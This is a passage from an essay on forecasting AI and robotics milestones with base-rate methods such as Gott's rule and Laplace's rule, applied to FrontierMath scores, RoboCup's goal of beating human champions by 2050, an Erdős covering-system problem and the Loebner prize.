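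Trend forecasts also have a weakness, because they depend on where the line starts. Forecasters commonly extend a score using its *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), which rise by similar amounts near 0% and near 100%. FrontierMath's best score was 2% when the survey began and jumped to 24% with OpenAI's o3. Extending a line from the 2% score through the 40.7% score at the end of 2025 gives 96% for the end of 2026, while starting from 24% gives 60%. The steeper line was much closer to the actual score, but nobody could have been sure of that in January 2026.

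Gott's rule would have done surprisingly well on FrontierMath with a pass mark of 90%. The benchmark was nine months old when Todd made his forecast, so the rule would have given a 64% chance that models would pass by the end of 2026. But it would have given the same chance for a pass mark of 30% or 100%, because it doesn't use the score.

Experts forecast poorly when a challenge has no score to track. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium problem by about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. The Riemann hypothesis was settled in November 2026. At the end of 2024, its median remaining lifetime was 165 years under Gott's rule and 69 years under the old 1% hazard for conjectures. The researchers' forecast of about 30 years was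 far too long, but it was the closest of the three, even allowing for the survey having asked about any such problem rather than this one.

### RoboCup's goal for 2050

RoboCup's goal of beating the human World Cup winners was 29 years old in December 2026, so Gott's rule gives a median of 29 more years and a 95% range from about 9 months to 1,131 years. The rule also gives a 45% chance of success by the end of 2050.

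The lower end of that range can't be right, because it implies a 2.5% chance that robots will beat the world champions by September 2027. Two teams of humanoid robots played eleven against eleven for the first time in July 2026, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). The German research centre DFKI, which helps run the winning team, reports that the match lasted only one half. The fields at a tournament in Beijing a month later were much larger than those at earlier RoboCup tournaments, according to DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing*, but they measured 22 by 14 metres, and a World Cup pitch has 23 times that area.

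The standard of play is also far from professional. In Asia Business Daily's *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament*, Cheng Hao, founder of the company that supplied the robots for a June 2025 event, compared them to children of five or six. The robots moved at up to one metre per second, while a fast professional sprints at more than nine. Matching that speed by 2050 would take just over three doublings, or one every seven or eight years, so speed alone needn't prevent a win. Nobody knows how long it will take robots to match professionals in tackling, passing and tactics.

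Progress seems to be accelerating. Cheng says that a year earlier the robots needed human safety assistants and broke easily when they fell, though a robot supplier has an interest in reporting progress. Robohub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026) reports that RoboCup's football leagues now focus mainly on humanoids, with 56 teams across three size divisions. Much of the work previously went into other kinds of robot.

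A forecast can combine this evidence in two stages. It would be extraordinary for robots to go from a child's standard to a champion's by the end of 2031, so a hazard of 1% a year seems reasonable until then. The later hazard is much harder to choose. There is also perhaps a 10% chance that the match never takes place, for example because no champions agree to risk injury against robots. The table shows how the forecast depends on the later hazard.

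| Hazard after 2031 | Reason for choosing it | Chance of a win by the end of 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | All 29 years count as failed attempts | 31% | 2070 |
| 4.5% | The average for prizes, ignoring age | 54% | 2048 |
| 8% | About midway between the average and the effort-based figure | 71% | 2041 |
| 11% | Effort grows by 11% a year | 79% | 2038 |

The 2% comes from the gamma prior used for partial pooling, which treats the prizes as one solution in 22 years. Adding RoboCup's 29 years without a solution gives 1/(22 + 29), or about 2%. Counting those 29 years moves the median date by 22 years, so age can still matter a lot.

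However, there is good reason not to count most of those years, because until 2026 no one could field two teams of eleven humanoid robots. No team could have beaten the champions in 2005 or 2015, however easy the goal later turns out to be. A year in which success was impossible is weak evidence about the chance of success once it becomes possible. Since effort is also growing, 8% seems the best of the four choices, and it makes a win by 2050 more likely than not. The figure is a judgement, and a forecaster who expects AI to speed up robot design could defend a higher one.

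### One of Erdős's open problems

Problem 7 on Bloom's website concerns *covering systems*, which are finite lists of arithmetic progressions with different step lengths, called moduli, that together include every whole number. For example, every whole number is a multiple of 2, a multiple of 3, one more than a multiple of 4, five more than a multiple of 6, or seven more than a multiple of 12. Erdős and John Selfridge asked whether a covering system can have only odd moduli greater than 1. Their question is one of the 68 conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, and *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of unsolved research problems, still listed it as open in October. The forecast below assumes it remained open in early December.

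The question is roughly 60 years old, so Gott's rule gives a 1.6% chance of a solution within a year. The historical rate for conjectures gives 1%. The group's rate of 1.2 a year, measured from August to October 2026, gives 70%.

The last figure is too high for a conjecture that is still open, because the easier ones were solved first. With a single model, returns on further spending fell quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom spent about $20,000 on GPT-6 Astra's official run, which produced three solutions, one of them over the price limit. Further attempts brought the total to more than $220,000 and added only two. A stronger model then achieved more than this extra spending had. OpenAI's October release solved up to 12 more, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that results in that release cost $100 to $1,000 each on average.

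This suggests counting models instead of months. If GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's internal model account for all 17 solutions, 51 of 68 conjectures, or 75%, have survived two models. Suppose the chance that a new model solves a surviving conjecture is 1/7 for the first model, 1/8 for the second, 1/9 for the third, and so on. This is Laplace's rule with a lower starting point, and it matches the record, since 6/7 × 7/8 = 75%. After m more models, the chance that a survivor is still open is

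8/9 × 9/10 × … = 8/(8 + m)

If all the conjectures were equally hard, each model would solve about 13% of those that remained, and the chance would not fall.

| Stronger models tried in the next year | Chance of a solution if all are equally hard | Chance if the easier ones went first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 44% | 33% |
| 8 | 68% | 50% |

Four models seems a reasonable guess. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the latest systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and AI companies released at least two stronger models in the second half of 2026. But people may not try every new model on problem 7. With four models, the forecast is about 33% within a year, which is less than half of what the group's rate implies and about twenty times what Gott's rule gives.

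That 33% is still a rough estimate. GPT-6 Astra solved 7% of the conjectures and the October model may have solved 19% of the rest, so the fitted sequence matches the total solved but not each model's share. The real chance rose because the second model was much stronger, and the next improvement may be larger or smaller. The October model fully solved only about 6% of all the problems it tried. At that rate, four models would give a 22% chance.

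Neither the form of problem 7 nor the partial progress on it clearly makes it easier or harder than the average for the group. A single example of an odd covering system would settle it, and a computer could check one quickly. Mathematicians have also proved that any such system must include a multiple of 3 among its moduli. But an example may not exist, and proving that would mean ruling out every possible system.

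Problem 7's age could still help to compare it with other conjectures in the group. Under the Lindy rule, a 60-year-old problem has half the hazard of a 30-year-old one. If that also held for AI systems, and the younger problem had the 33% chance, problem 7 would have an 18% chance, more than ten times the 1.6% from age alone. The evidence for even this smaller adjustment is weak, because the oldest conjecture in the group was among the first five that AI solved.

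### When years count as attempts

The case for using age was stronger for the Loebner grand prize in 2016 than for RoboCup or problem 7 in 2026. The prize's organisers had held a contest every year from 1991 to 2015, giving programs 25 real chances to win under broadly similar conditions. Forecasters had no steadily rising score to extrapolate, and nobody could say how far the programs were from passing a test with sound and pictures.

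After 25 contests without a winner, Laplace's rule gives a 10/36 chance, or 28%, of a win in the next ten, if every contest has the same unknown chance of producing a winner. Gott's rule also gives 28%. Only four more contests took place, and nobody won. Laplace's rule gives a 4/30 chance, or 13%, of a win in those four. A forecaster with no other information could reasonably have used these figures. But most of the entries were chatbots with replies written in advance, so the 25 failures are much weaker evidence about the language models that developers built after the last contest.
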